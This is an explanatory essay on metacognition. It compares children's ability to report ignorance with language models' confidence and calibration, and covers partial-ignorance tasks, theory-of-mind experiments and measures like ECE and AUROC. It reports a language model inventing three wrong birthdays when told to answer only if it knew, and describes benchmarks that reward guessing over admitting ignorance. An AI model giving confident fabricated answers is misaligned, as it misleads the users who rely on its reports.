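# Does scaling give artificial systems knowledge of what they know?

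## What does it mean for a person or a model to report what it knows?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A student uses it when deciding to reread a chapter, and a passer-by uses it when telling a lost tourist, "I don't know the way." Psychologists have studied how it develops in children since the 1970s. Since about 2023, a growing number of computer scientists have asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything like it.

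Children and models can fail to report what they know in ways that look alike. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, showed 3- and 4-year-olds two toys, put one of them in a box behind a screen, and asked, "Do you know what's inside the box or do you not know?" The children could not have known which toy it was, but they tended to say that they knew. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

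Both the children and the model had the words to admit ignorance. The same children did much better at admitting it when they had seen no toys beforehand, and "I don't know" is a common phrase in the text from which models learn. They failed at the step from being ignorant to reporting it. Does larger-scale training bring the ability to report ignorance, or does that ability need capacities that more scale may not supply? Research on people suggests some candidates, chiefly an understanding of minds and of how beliefs can differ from reality, but whether the human case applies to machines at all is disputed.

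### Monitoring, control and saying so

The word "metacognition" has had two meanings almost from the start. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the child psychologist John Flavell coined it to mean "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena", or thinking about thinking. Flavell considered metacognition in this sense a kind of social cognition, continuous with people's understanding of one another.

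Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into an object level, where remembering and perceiving happen, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. A student learning vocabulary monitors how well she has learned a word and stops studying it once her estimate reaches her target. This process can run normally even when the estimate is wrong. In one experiment they describe, researchers told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and the students later recalled 49% of the items.

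For this reason Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as the output of an instrument whose distortions need measuring, much as an optics researcher treats the images from a telescope under test. The same approach suits language models. If a model outputs "I am 90% sure", that sentence is data, and researchers need to do further work to find out whether anything inside the model corresponds to it.

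The two meanings roughly match a distinction that matters throughout the research on children and animals. Procedural metacognition is acting on one's uncertainty without representing it as a state of mind. Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, showed 82 children heavily pixelated pictures of familiar things. The children pressed a green button if they recognized a picture and a red one to skip it. Afterwards they had to name every picture, including those they had skipped, so the researchers could check whether they had skipped the ones they could not make out. The children's choices did reflect what they could see, but a child could press the red button because of a feeling of difficulty, without thinking "I don't know what this is."

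Explicit metacognition is representing one's own state of knowledge as such and reporting it. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I do not know where the object is" and found that even 3-year-olds can make such reports when a partner needs their advice. Some theorists count only the explicit form as metacognition, because a creature that merely hesitates has made no judgment about its own mind. Others count feelings of uncertainty as a simpler kind of metacognition.

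Researchers can roughly tell the two forms apart in children by whether a child answers with a button or a sentence. This does not help with language models, because nearly everything a model does comes out as text. A model might output the same "I don't know" either to express a represented fact about its own knowledge or because questions of that type usually get that reply. In the second case, the phrase serves the same function as the red button.

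### Theory of mind and metarepresentation

A speaker who says "I don't know" and means it seems to need some idea of what knowing is. Psychologists study that idea as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others or oneself. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, gives the example of an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Such reasoning relies on a mind-world distinction, the understanding that what someone believes can differ from how things are. The woman may think her phone is in her purse when it is on the kitchen table.

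The standard test of this grasp is the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Four- and 5-year-olds often say the cupboard, but most 3-year-olds point to the drawer, where the chocolate is. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that, across countries and versions of the task, children go from performing worse than chance to better than chance over the preschool years.

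Bloom and German (2000) explain why the belief in the story has to be false. If Maxi's chocolate had stayed where he left it, a child could correctly predict where he would search just by knowing where the chocolate was, without thinking about Maxi's mind. Researchers can also ask about the child's own earlier belief. They show the child a crayon box, let the child discover candies in it, and ask what the child thought was inside before opening it.

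Researchers usually take passing such a test as evidence of metarepresentation. Sperber (2000), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, explains the term as a second-order representation, or a representation of another representation. A town map is a representation, and the remark "this map puts the station on the wrong side of the river" is a metarepresentation because it treats the map as something that can be inaccurate. "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard" similarly represents Maxi's belief, which can be false, and "I don't know which toy is in the box" represents the speaker's own state of mind.

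Some authors count all of this as one ability. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* classifies explaining behavior by beliefs and desires as explicit metacognition, whether the behavior is one's own or someone else's. But if reasoning about oneself and reasoning about others are the same ability by definition, we can't ask whether a child or a model might reason well about Maxi's ignorance and badly about its own. It is better to use separate terms and test how closely the abilities are related.

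### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pretraining they run the function over an enormous body of text and adjust it so that the tokens that actually follow get higher probability. In mathematical terms they minimize the cross-entropy loss

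$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution $p$, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. No term in this formula stands for knowledge or ignorance.

Even so, Kalai and colleagues show that minimizing this loss tends to produce probabilities that match how often outputs occur in the training text. Suppose a model gives its favored outputs too much probability overall. Shrinking all of those probabilities by one constant factor would lower the loss, so if the model is flexible enough for such a change, training should already have made it. The argument covers only one dividing line between likely and unlikely outputs, so it doesn't prove that the probabilities are right at every level. A model whose probabilities do match will still produce falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays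 in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on sample answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. This can spoil the match that pretraining produced between the model's probabilities and its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but reinforcement learning made the match worse.

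Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data and computing power without adding a component or objective for the capacity in question. A larger model trained on more text predicts text better, and it might also gain self-knowledge, since good prediction requires keeping track of which statements are likely to be true. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, interpret earlier studies as a sign that larger models have better confidence judgments. The definition excludes added objectives because, if a developer rewards a model for admitting ignorance and the model then admits it more often, the cause may be the reward rather than the model's size.

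### Where a model's confidence shows

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. They can look at the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, such as the letters A, B, C and D in a multiple-choice test. This is harder with open questions, because a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same fact. A common remedy is to have the model produce an answer, ask it whether that answer is true, and use the probability of the token "true" as the measure. Researchers can also ask for verbalized confidence, such as "I'm 70% sure", which the model generates in the same way as any other text. Or they can check whether the model abstains, either by declining to answer or by outputting "I don't know".

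These readings often disagree. Steyvers and Peters report that output probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence does. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), concludes that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully in words. It also finds no agreed definition of metacognition for models, and many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its answer. Studies that use different definitions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "metacognition" without contradicting each other.

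Abstention is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because it depends on what a wrong answer costs. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know". Under that rule an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining scores zero, so even a wild guess pays. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a threshold $t$ in the instructions and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The expected score of an answer becomes

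$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, an error costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is right more than nine times in ten. A model that developers have tuned to score well under the usual rule may answer everything even if its internal probabilities mark some of the answers as poor bets. So the three invented birthdays do not show by themselves that DeepSeek-V3 had no usable signal of its own ignorance.

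### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct: of all the answers given with 75% confidence, 75% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

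where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence there. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Its common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$. Then

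$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer got more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is what coin-flipping would give.

A model that gets 70 of 100 answers right and gives each of the 100 a confidence of 70% has zero calibration error, because all the answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. The 70% is accurate for the whole batch but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

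A second model also gets 70 answers right. It gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Its calibration error is also zero. Of the 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,296 and ties in 708. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. A third model might give every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, but still set its confidence levels too high. The table shows the results when each model answers only if its confidence is above 80%.

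| Confidence attached to 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | AUROC | Answers given above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.5 | None |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 60, of which 54 right |
| 95% on the 70 right, 85% on the 30 wrong | 0.29 | 1 | All 100, of which 70 right |

Anyone who notices the third model's pattern can correct for it by moving the threshold to 90%, which gives 70 right answers and no errors. No similar change would help the first model, because its confidence contains no information about individual answers. Real models usually fall somewhere between the two. Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was also overconfident.

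A high AUROC does not show what a model's confidence is based on. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they often invent the birthdays of less famous academics. Someone who had never used a particular model could predict this from the names alone. A model that had learned the same rule of thumb, and gave high confidence for famous people and low confidence for obscure ones, would separate its right answers from its wrong ones quite well without using any information about its own state.

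## When can children say that they do not know?

Children act on their own uncertainty long before they can put it into words. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) played a memory game with 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, closed a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds, and asked the infant to point to where the toy was. On some trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could not know where it was.

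During practice, half of the infants learned that they could ask for help by looking their parent in the eyes, and the parent would then push the correct box forward. The other infants' parents stayed passive. In the test, infants who could ask for help chose the correct box 66% of the time when they pointed, against 56% for the others and 50% for guessing. Both groups pointed correctly on about the same share of all trials, but the infants who could ask for help made fewer errors, so they mostly asked when they would otherwise have been wrong. If having a parent in the game had simply made them more attentive, they should have pointed correctly on more trials. They also asked more often after longer delays and when they had not seen the hiding.

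There is little sign that the infants had learned to avoid the kinds of trial that seldom led to a reward. Each infant had at most two test trials at each level of difficulty, and requests for help did not become more common as the game went on. The result doesn't hold for every infant. Fourteen of the 40 who could ask for help never did, and these 14 pointed no better than the infants without that option.

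Younger infants show signs of monitoring too. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, Goupil and Kouider (2016) let 18-month-olds point to the box where they thought a toy was hidden and then search inside it. The toy was always out of reach, but infants searched longer when they had pointed to the correct box. This held only after the shortest delay, the only one at which they pointed correctly more often than chance. Goupil and Kouider also recorded brain activity in 12-month-olds while flashing faces on one side of a screen. When a face stayed up long enough for the infants to find it reliably, looking to the wrong side produced an electrical signal much like the one adults produce after a mistake, although it came later.

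Toddlers also look for information they lack. In *Do apes and children know what they have seen?*, Call and Carpenter (2001) hid a sticker in one of two or three tubes. Most of the children, who were two and a half, looked into the tubes more often before choosing one if they had not seen the sticker go in. In *Gesture and Meta-Ignorance*, Bartz, Rowe and colleagues (2017) followed 64 children from 14 to 42 months of age and reported that children turn up their palms to mean "I don't know" before they say it.

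Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge this behavior involves. In *Developing a Reflective Mind* (2019), Goupil and Kouider describe young children as "reflecting on their own cognitive states", and the help-seeking study treats a request for help as explicit metacognition because the infant communicates it to someone. Meyer and colleagues classify the same behavior as procedural, since an infant might look at her parent simply because she has a weak memory of where the toy is. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) argue that studies of toddlers show children recognizing that they lack information, but not considering that a belief they have already formed might be wrong.

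### The partial-ignorance task

Once children can answer the question "Do you know?", researchers can test their reports directly. In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) tested 92 Austrian children aged from just under three to seven. The experimenter hid a toy in a shoebox behind a screen and asked, "Do you know now which toy is inside or do you not know?"

The children answered this question twice in each of three situations. In the full-ignorance version, they had seen no toys beforehand. In the full-knowledge version, they had seen the toy in the box. In the partial-ignorance version, they first saw and named two toys, such as a pig and a train, and the experimenter then hid one of them in the box. They did not know which of the two it was, so the right answer was still "I don't know." The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

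| Age | Full ignorance | Partial ignorance | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97 | 22 | 88 |
| 4 | 84 | 31 | 97 |
| 5 | 80 | 35 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Children of every age did well when they had full knowledge or none. When they had only partial knowledge, most children under six claimed to know, and the rate of correct answers rose from 35% to 93% between ages five and six.

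The younger children might have simply blurted out the name of a toy they had seen. To check this, the experimenter asked those who claimed knowledge, "Do you really know that or are you just guessing?" and counted an admission of guessing as correct. Of the 45 children under six who were asked this, only five admitted to guessing. A general wish to look clever doesn't explain the errors either, since the same children readily admitted ignorance when they had seen no toys. When asked how they knew, most repeated that they knew or said nothing. A few gave reasons that could not be true, such as "My mother has told me."

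Rohwer and colleagues think that young children answer by checking whether a plausible answer comes easily to mind. A child who has just seen a pig and a train, but not which one went into the box, thinks of the pig, feels able to answer, and says that she knows. If she has seen no toys, nothing comes to mind and she says that she doesn't know. If she has seen the toy in the box, the right answer comes to mind and she says, correctly, that she knows. The rule works in those last two cases but fails when she can make a good guess and doesn't know the answer.

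Adults use ease of recall too, but they also check whether they have evidence for an answer. Someone asked for the capital of New York State may think first of New York City, but she will not normally claim to know the answer until she has recalled a fact about the capital, which is Albany. A child who has seen two toys has no such fact about the box and, on this account, doesn't look for one. Judging knowledge by ease of recall would work badly for a language model, because a model can produce a plausible birthday for almost anyone.

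Children might instead be weighing the risk of error. With two toys, a guess is right half the time, which may feel close enough to knowing. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 101 children, showing them 2, 3, 5 or 10 toys before hiding one. The chance of a wrong guess rose from 50% to 90%, but the children's answers did not differ reliably with the number of toys. This favors the idea that they go by ease. But it is a null result from small groups, with only 13 three-year-olds and 17 four-year-olds, and the researchers accept that a yes-or-no question may miss finer differences in children's uncertainty.

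An earlier study that Rohwer and colleagues cite also fits this account. Children heard new facts about animals, such as that a tiger's stripes are camouflage. A few minutes later, 86% of four-year-olds and 57% of five-year-olds insisted that they had known these facts for a long time. If children judge only by whether an answer comes to mind now, they have no reason to notice that they have just learned it.

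Children also seem to judge other people's knowledge by a different rule than their own. Five-year-olds in one experiment rated their certainty about their own guess at 77%, while five-year-olds in another experiment with a similar task rated someone else's guess at 49%. Rohwer and colleagues suggest that children judge others by whether they saw what happened, but judge themselves by whether an answer comes to mind. If so, a child could understand that not seeing means not knowing and still fail to apply this to herself.

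The evidence for late development was always mixed, though. Two studies from 1989 had found that even three-year-olds could report their ignorance after seeing the possible objects. Rohwer and colleagues reply that the children in those studies probably kept the objects in mind less well, which made the task more like full ignorance. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

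### Declining to tell someone else

Kim and colleagues tested whether children who claim to know something would also offer to tell someone else. They tested 36 children, half aged three and half aged four, with an adult called Max who could not see the box. The experimenter said, "Max wants to know what's inside the box," and asked whether the child could help, adding that it was fine not to. The children agreed on 63% of trials when they had seen which toy went in, on 47% when they had seen two possible toys, and on 33% when they had seen none. About five minutes later, they were asked directly whether they knew what was in the box, and they tended to get this wrong when they had seen two possible toys.

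So the less the children knew, the less willing they were to tell Max. But declining is an imperfect sign of uncertainty. Even when fully informed, children turned down more than a third of the requests, perhaps out of shyness, and when partly ignorant they still volunteered an answer almost half the time. The researchers also recorded shrugs, head tilts and similar gestures. Four-year-olds made these about as often after seeing two possible toys as after seeing none, and less often when they knew the answer. Three-year-olds' gestures did not vary reliably with what they knew.

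The children may have held back and then said that they knew because they only partly understand the word "know", well enough for clear cases of knowledge and ignorance but not for the case in between. Or they may want to contribute, perhaps more strongly when nobody will act on what they say. Also, a child has to settle on one particular toy to help Max, but she can say "I know" without settling on anything. Kim and colleagues concede that this difference might explain the gap even if the children were unaware of their ignorance, but they add that a child who notices that she has nothing specific to tell Max is already monitoring her own information to some degree.

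Children's actions do not always show awareness of ignorance before their words do. In a pilot study by Rohwer and colleagues, 57 children aged three to eight knew that either a cat or a dog was in a closed animal house. They could leave a fish, which only the cat could eat, a bone, which only the dog could eat, or both. They won a star if they left both and lost a star if they left only one. Until school age, children tended to leave only one food, even though they did not have to say anything about knowledge.

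### Three-year-olds who admit ignorance

Meyer and colleagues suspected that the direct question was part of the problem. When an adult hides a toy and then asks whether the child knows which one it is, the adult already has the answer, so the child's reply is of no use to anyone. The researchers designed a version of the task in which someone needed the reply, and ran four preregistered studies with 195 German children.

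In the main version, one experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box and left. A second adult, the child's partner, could not see the animal but would earn a sticker for naming it correctly. The partner asked the child for help and followed any advice the child gave. On full-knowledge trials the child could see the animal through a clear window in the box, while on partial-ignorance trials the child sat at a blurry window.

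In Study 1a the partner asked, "Can you tell me which animal it is?" and the researchers counted any sign of uncertainty, including "Maybe the sheep?" and attempts to peek. Children who gave these responses might not have been reporting on their own knowledge, so in Study 1b the partner asked, "Do you know which animal it is?" and only a clear denial counted, such as "No, I don't know", a shake of the head, or a "no" when the partner asked, after a guess, whether the child knew this. Study 2 replaced the blurry window with an opaque wall, in case the blur had been a constant visual reminder. Study 3 kept the wall but removed the partner, so the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question. The table shows how often children admitted ignorance.

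| Study | Who asked | Child's view under partial ignorance | Age | Full knowledge | Partial ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (any sign of uncertainty) | Partner | Blurry window | 3 | 21% | 84% |
| 1a (any sign of uncertainty) | Partner | Blurry window | 5 | 22% | 89% |
| 1b | Partner | Blurry window | 3 | 2% | 81% |
| 1b | Partner | Blurry window | 5 | 6% | 61% |
| 2 | Partner | Opaque wall | 3 | 3% | 63% |
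| 3 | Experimenter | Opaque wall | 3 | 5% | 45% |

Three-year-olds in the earlier experiments admitted partial ignorance on far fewer trials, 22% in Rohwer and colleagues' study and 30% in Kim and colleagues'. In the studies with a partner, about 90% of the children who admitted ignorance did so at the first question, so the new result doesn't seem to come from pressing them until they changed their answer. The children also almost never denied knowledge when they could see the animal, so they weren't denying it regardless of what they had seen.

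The cause of the improvement is much less clear. Taking away the blurry window lowered the rate from 81% to 63%, and taking away the partner lowered it again to 45%, but neither drop was statistically significant. With about 32 children in each study, moderate effects could easily have gone undetected, so the control studies don't rule out that the partner matters. But even without a partner, the 45% rate was well above the earlier rates, so something else about the procedure probably made the task easier.

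One possible explanation is the contrast between the sides of the box. Each child had trials in which she could see the animal and trials in which she couldn't, and this may have made the difference between knowing and not knowing more obvious. Consistent with this, children in Study 2 admitted ignorance more often if they had done the full-knowledge trials first. A child might even have learned to answer "yes" at the window and "no" at the wall. The warm-up in the studies with a partner may also have helped, because it taught children that it was acceptable to say they were unsure.

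Even so, the results rule out the strongest claim about late development, that children cannot report partial ignorance before about six. The names of the three animals should have come to mind as easily as the pig and the train, but most three-year-olds with a partner did not assume that they knew the answer just because they could think of a possible one. Young children may go by ease of recall when nothing prompts them to check further. If so, the change around six is in how reliably they check without a prompt.

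Study 1b is also hard to reconcile with steady improvement with age, since five-year-olds admitted ignorance less often than three-year-olds (61% against 81%). All of the children came from one German university town and its surroundings, so the exact rates should carry little weight until other laboratories have repeated the work.

### Does explicit metacognition serve communication?

Meyer and colleagues added a partner because of a theory about what explicit metacognition is for. In *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, Chris Frith of University College London proposes that its major function, and perhaps its only one, is to improve how people work together. A person can slow down or look again without reporting her uncertainty, but she does need to report it if somebody else is going to rely on her.

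Frith supports this partly by showing how much people can do without accurate self-reports. In one experiment he describes, experimenters secretly corrected some of the errors skilled typists made on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after errors they had really made but not after the inserted ones, so some process was tracking their actual performance. Yet many of them accepted the blame for the inserted errors and did not notice the corrections.

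Frith argues that people make explicit reports, despite this unreliability, because the reports help them in groups. When people discuss what they have perceived, they can detect faint signals more accurately than they would alone, even if nobody tells them whether they were right. For example, if two hikers disagree about which path they took that morning, they will usually do better to trust the one who is surer, but only if they can tell each other how sure they are and their confidence has some connection with being right.

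In *Supra-Personal Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, Shea, Frith and colleagues (2014) develop this into a theory of two systems. The simpler one works implicitly, controls processes within an individual and exists in many animals. The richer one, which is probably unique to humans, lets people share information about their own thinking and so controls processes across several people. An infant who searches longer in the correct box needs only the simpler system, while a child who warns her partner that she doesn't know which animal is in the box uses the richer one.

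Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, argue that some human forms of metacognition may have a social origin instead of being genetic adaptations. These forms include how people distinguish, interpret and communicate their own metacognitive states. Meyer and colleagues consider whether something similar happens in childhood, with children first reporting their uncertainty to others and later applying the same skill to their private thinking. This claim about origin goes further than the claim about function, because an ability could be most useful in cooperation without having developed through it.

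The children's data fit the theory only loosely. It predicts that three-year-olds should do better with a partner who needs their advice. They did, by 63% to 45%, but that difference could be chance. The children in Kim and colleagues' study were also more accurate when Max needed to know, but the question changed along with the audience. Goupil and colleagues, who studied help-seeking in infants, suggest that communicating uncertainty helps children learn from adults as well as cooperate with them. A 20-month-old clearly benefits if she can get her parent to point out the right box.

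The theory is also hard to test with spoken answers, because even in the condition without a partner, an adult asked a question and the child replied. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been "social enough" to help. The animal house is closer to a solitary test, since the child chose the food to win stars for herself, and young children did poorly on it. But a child who bets on the cat because it came to mind first would do just as poorly, whatever explicit metacognition is for.

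## Does reporting one's own knowledge depend on theory of mind?

A child who warns her partner that she doesn't know which animal is in the box is applying the idea of knowledge to herself. When she works out that he can't know either, she applies it to him. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether she uses the same ability for both. If she does, anyone who struggles to understand other minds should also struggle to report their own knowledge, whereas if the abilities are separate, a person could have either without the other.

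### Three theories and what they predict

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, tested three theories. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher on the team, had proposed the first, the one-system theory. It holds that people have a single capacity for attributing mental states, which evolved for understanding others, and that they know their own minds by turning it on themselves. On this theory, people have more evidence about themselves, because they can also draw on their inner speech, bodily feelings and mental images, but they interpret it the same way they interpret other people's behavior.

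Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a two-systems theory, in which one brain network attributes mental states to oneself and another attributes them to others. The two networks may use the same concepts, but damage to either could leave the other intact.

In Alvin Goldman's theory, understanding others depends on self-knowledge. People imagine themselves in another person's situation, notice what they would think, and attribute those thoughts to that person. To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, a child would imagine having left it in the cupboard and notice where she would then think it was. Someone with a weak imagination could therefore have trouble understanding other minds but still know her own. But anything that disturbs her self-knowledge should also disturb her understanding of others.

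Goldman's theory explains the common impression that people know their own thoughts more directly than anyone else's, and how they can interpret each other quickly without working through a complicated theory of behavior. But it doesn't explain how a brain gains direct access to its own states, or why projection works on people with very different beliefs and tastes. The one-system theory easily explains why people use the same words, such as "think" and "know", for themselves and for others. It has more difficulty explaining the impression of direct access, which on this theory is partly an illusion.

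The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki questions an assumption shared by all three theories, that people attribute mental states in order to describe them. Suppose a man says that Team A will definitely win and then bets a fortune on Team B. His friends can conclude that he didn't believe what he said, but they can also tell him that the bet makes no sense given what he believes, and he may change it. Criticism can thus bring his behavior into line with the belief they attribute to him, whereas criticizing the weather can't make it match a forecast. Zawidzki compares concepts such as belief to social roles such as parent or teacher. People learn from their culture what a believer is supposed to do and try to live up to it, which makes them easier to predict and to work with. A child who says "I know" would then be doing more than describing herself, because others can now ask her how she knows.

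On Zawidzki's account, children need procedural metacognition to learn these concepts, but explicit reports also depend on what a culture teaches. The account makes no special prediction about the experiments that follow, but it suggests that the relationship between knowing oneself and knowing others could vary with upbringing.

The other three theories do make different predictions. One way to compare the theories is to study the confidence judgments of autistic people, many of whom find theory-of-mind tests hard. Another is to have people judge their own confidence while doing a second task that uses theory of mind.

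| Theory | Do autistic people judge their confidence less accurately? | Does a simultaneous theory-of-mind task make confidence judgments less accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| One system (Carruthers) | Yes | Yes |
| Two systems (Nichols and Stich) | No | No |
| Self-knowledge first (Goldman) | No | Yes |

### Confidence and gambling in autistic children

In their first experiment, Nicholson and colleagues tested 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 others of similar age and IQ. The average age was about 13. On each of 60 trials, participants saw two patches and had three seconds to pick the one with more pixels or, in another version, the lighter shade of blue.

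In the explicit task, participants next saw the question "Are you confident?" Those who answered yes won 30 points if they had picked the right patch and lost 30 if they had not. Those who answered no won or lost 10. In the implicit task, participants instead chose between a triangle, which put 30 points at stake, and a circle, which put 10 at stake. The experimenters avoided mentioning confidence. The two tasks therefore had the same structure and payoffs. Everyone did the implicit task first so that they would not carry over from the explicit task the habit of asking themselves how sure they were.

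The implicit task was modeled on a gambling task designed for monkeys. Nicholson and colleagues suspected that people could do well on it without thinking about their own minds. An easy choice feels good, and people who feel good take more risks, so a participant might pick the triangle after an easy trial without thinking anything like "I'm sure I got that right."

A fair comparison has to allow for eyesight, because it is easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when the patches are easier to tell apart. The researchers therefore used two measures. The first, $d'$, is how well a participant distinguished the patches. The second, meta-$d'$, is the value of $d'$ that the participant's confidence answers would imply if they drew on all the information behind the choice of patch. Dividing one by the other gives

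$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflected all the perceptual information, and 0 means that confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

The two groups were equally good at telling the patches apart. On the explicit task, the autistic group had an average M-ratio of 0.51, against 1.45 for the comparison group. These averages differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation ($d = 0.67$), and the data were about five times as likely if the groups really differed as if they did not. On the gambling task, the autistic group scored higher, 1.04 against 0.60, but this difference could easily have been chance. The evidence that the groups differed more on one task than on the other was borderline ($p = 0.05$).

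The one-system theory predicts this result, provided that the gambling task does not require people to represent their own uncertainty. Scores on the two tasks were also uncorrelated ($r = -0.001$), which would be odd if both measured the same self-knowledge.

But the experiment can't rule out the other theories. Autism might affect two separate systems, or it might affect self-knowledge first and thereby weaken theory of mind, which would fit a version of the self-knowledge-first theory other than Goldman's. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and tried to rule out the first with an experiment on non-autistic people.

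### Confidence judgments with theory of mind occupied

The experiment had 160 students in four groups of 40. Each student did either the confidence task or the gambling task, now for real money, and half of them did a second task at the same time. In the second task, they listened through headphones to actors speaking short phrases, and after each phrase they chose which of two words described the speaker's state of mind. For "That's not what I was told", the right answer was "uneasy" and the wrong one was "provoked".

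The second task had little effect on gambling: the M-ratio was 1.33 without it and 1.08 with it ($d = 0.24$, not significant). On the confidence task, it lowered the M-ratio from 1.52 to 0.02 ($d = 0.47$). The students could still tell the patches apart just as well, so their confidence judgments had got worse.

Any second task might have had this effect by taking up attention, so in a third experiment, new groups of 31 people did the confidence task while judging whether each speaker was male or female. One group heard the original phrases. Because listeners might pick up a speaker's feelings without trying, the other group heard the sentences in a flat voice with the words in reverse order, such as "home at helps never he". The table gives the average scores on the confidence task.

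| Second task | $d'$ | meta-$d'$ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Speaker's state of mind | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Speaker's sex, original phrases | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Speaker's sex, reversed sentences | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Only the theory-of-mind task lowered students' M-ratios. Students given that task had lower M-ratios than both control groups ($d = 0.49$ and $0.62$), and neither control group differed reliably from the students who had no second task. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that confidence judgments and theory of mind compete for the same resources.

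The rest of the table makes this conclusion less secure. The average M-ratio of 0.02, which suggests that the students had lost almost all sense of when they were right, is partly an effect of dividing by $d'$. If a participant can barely tell the patches apart, $d'$ is close to zero and the ratio can become extreme. For example, a meta-$d'$ of −0.4 divided by a $d'$ of 0.1 gives −4. The M-ratios in this condition had a standard deviation of 3.98, so a few such values could have lowered the average substantially.

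Since $d'$ was similar in all four conditions, meta-$d'$ can be compared directly, and it fell only from 1.76 to 1.13. These students could still tell their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well. Meta-$d'$ was about as low (1.14) in people who only judged the speaker's sex from the original phrases. They may have picked up the speakers' feelings automatically, as the researchers had feared, or listening to expressive speech may be distracting. The group that heard reversed sentences scored in between, which fits either explanation.

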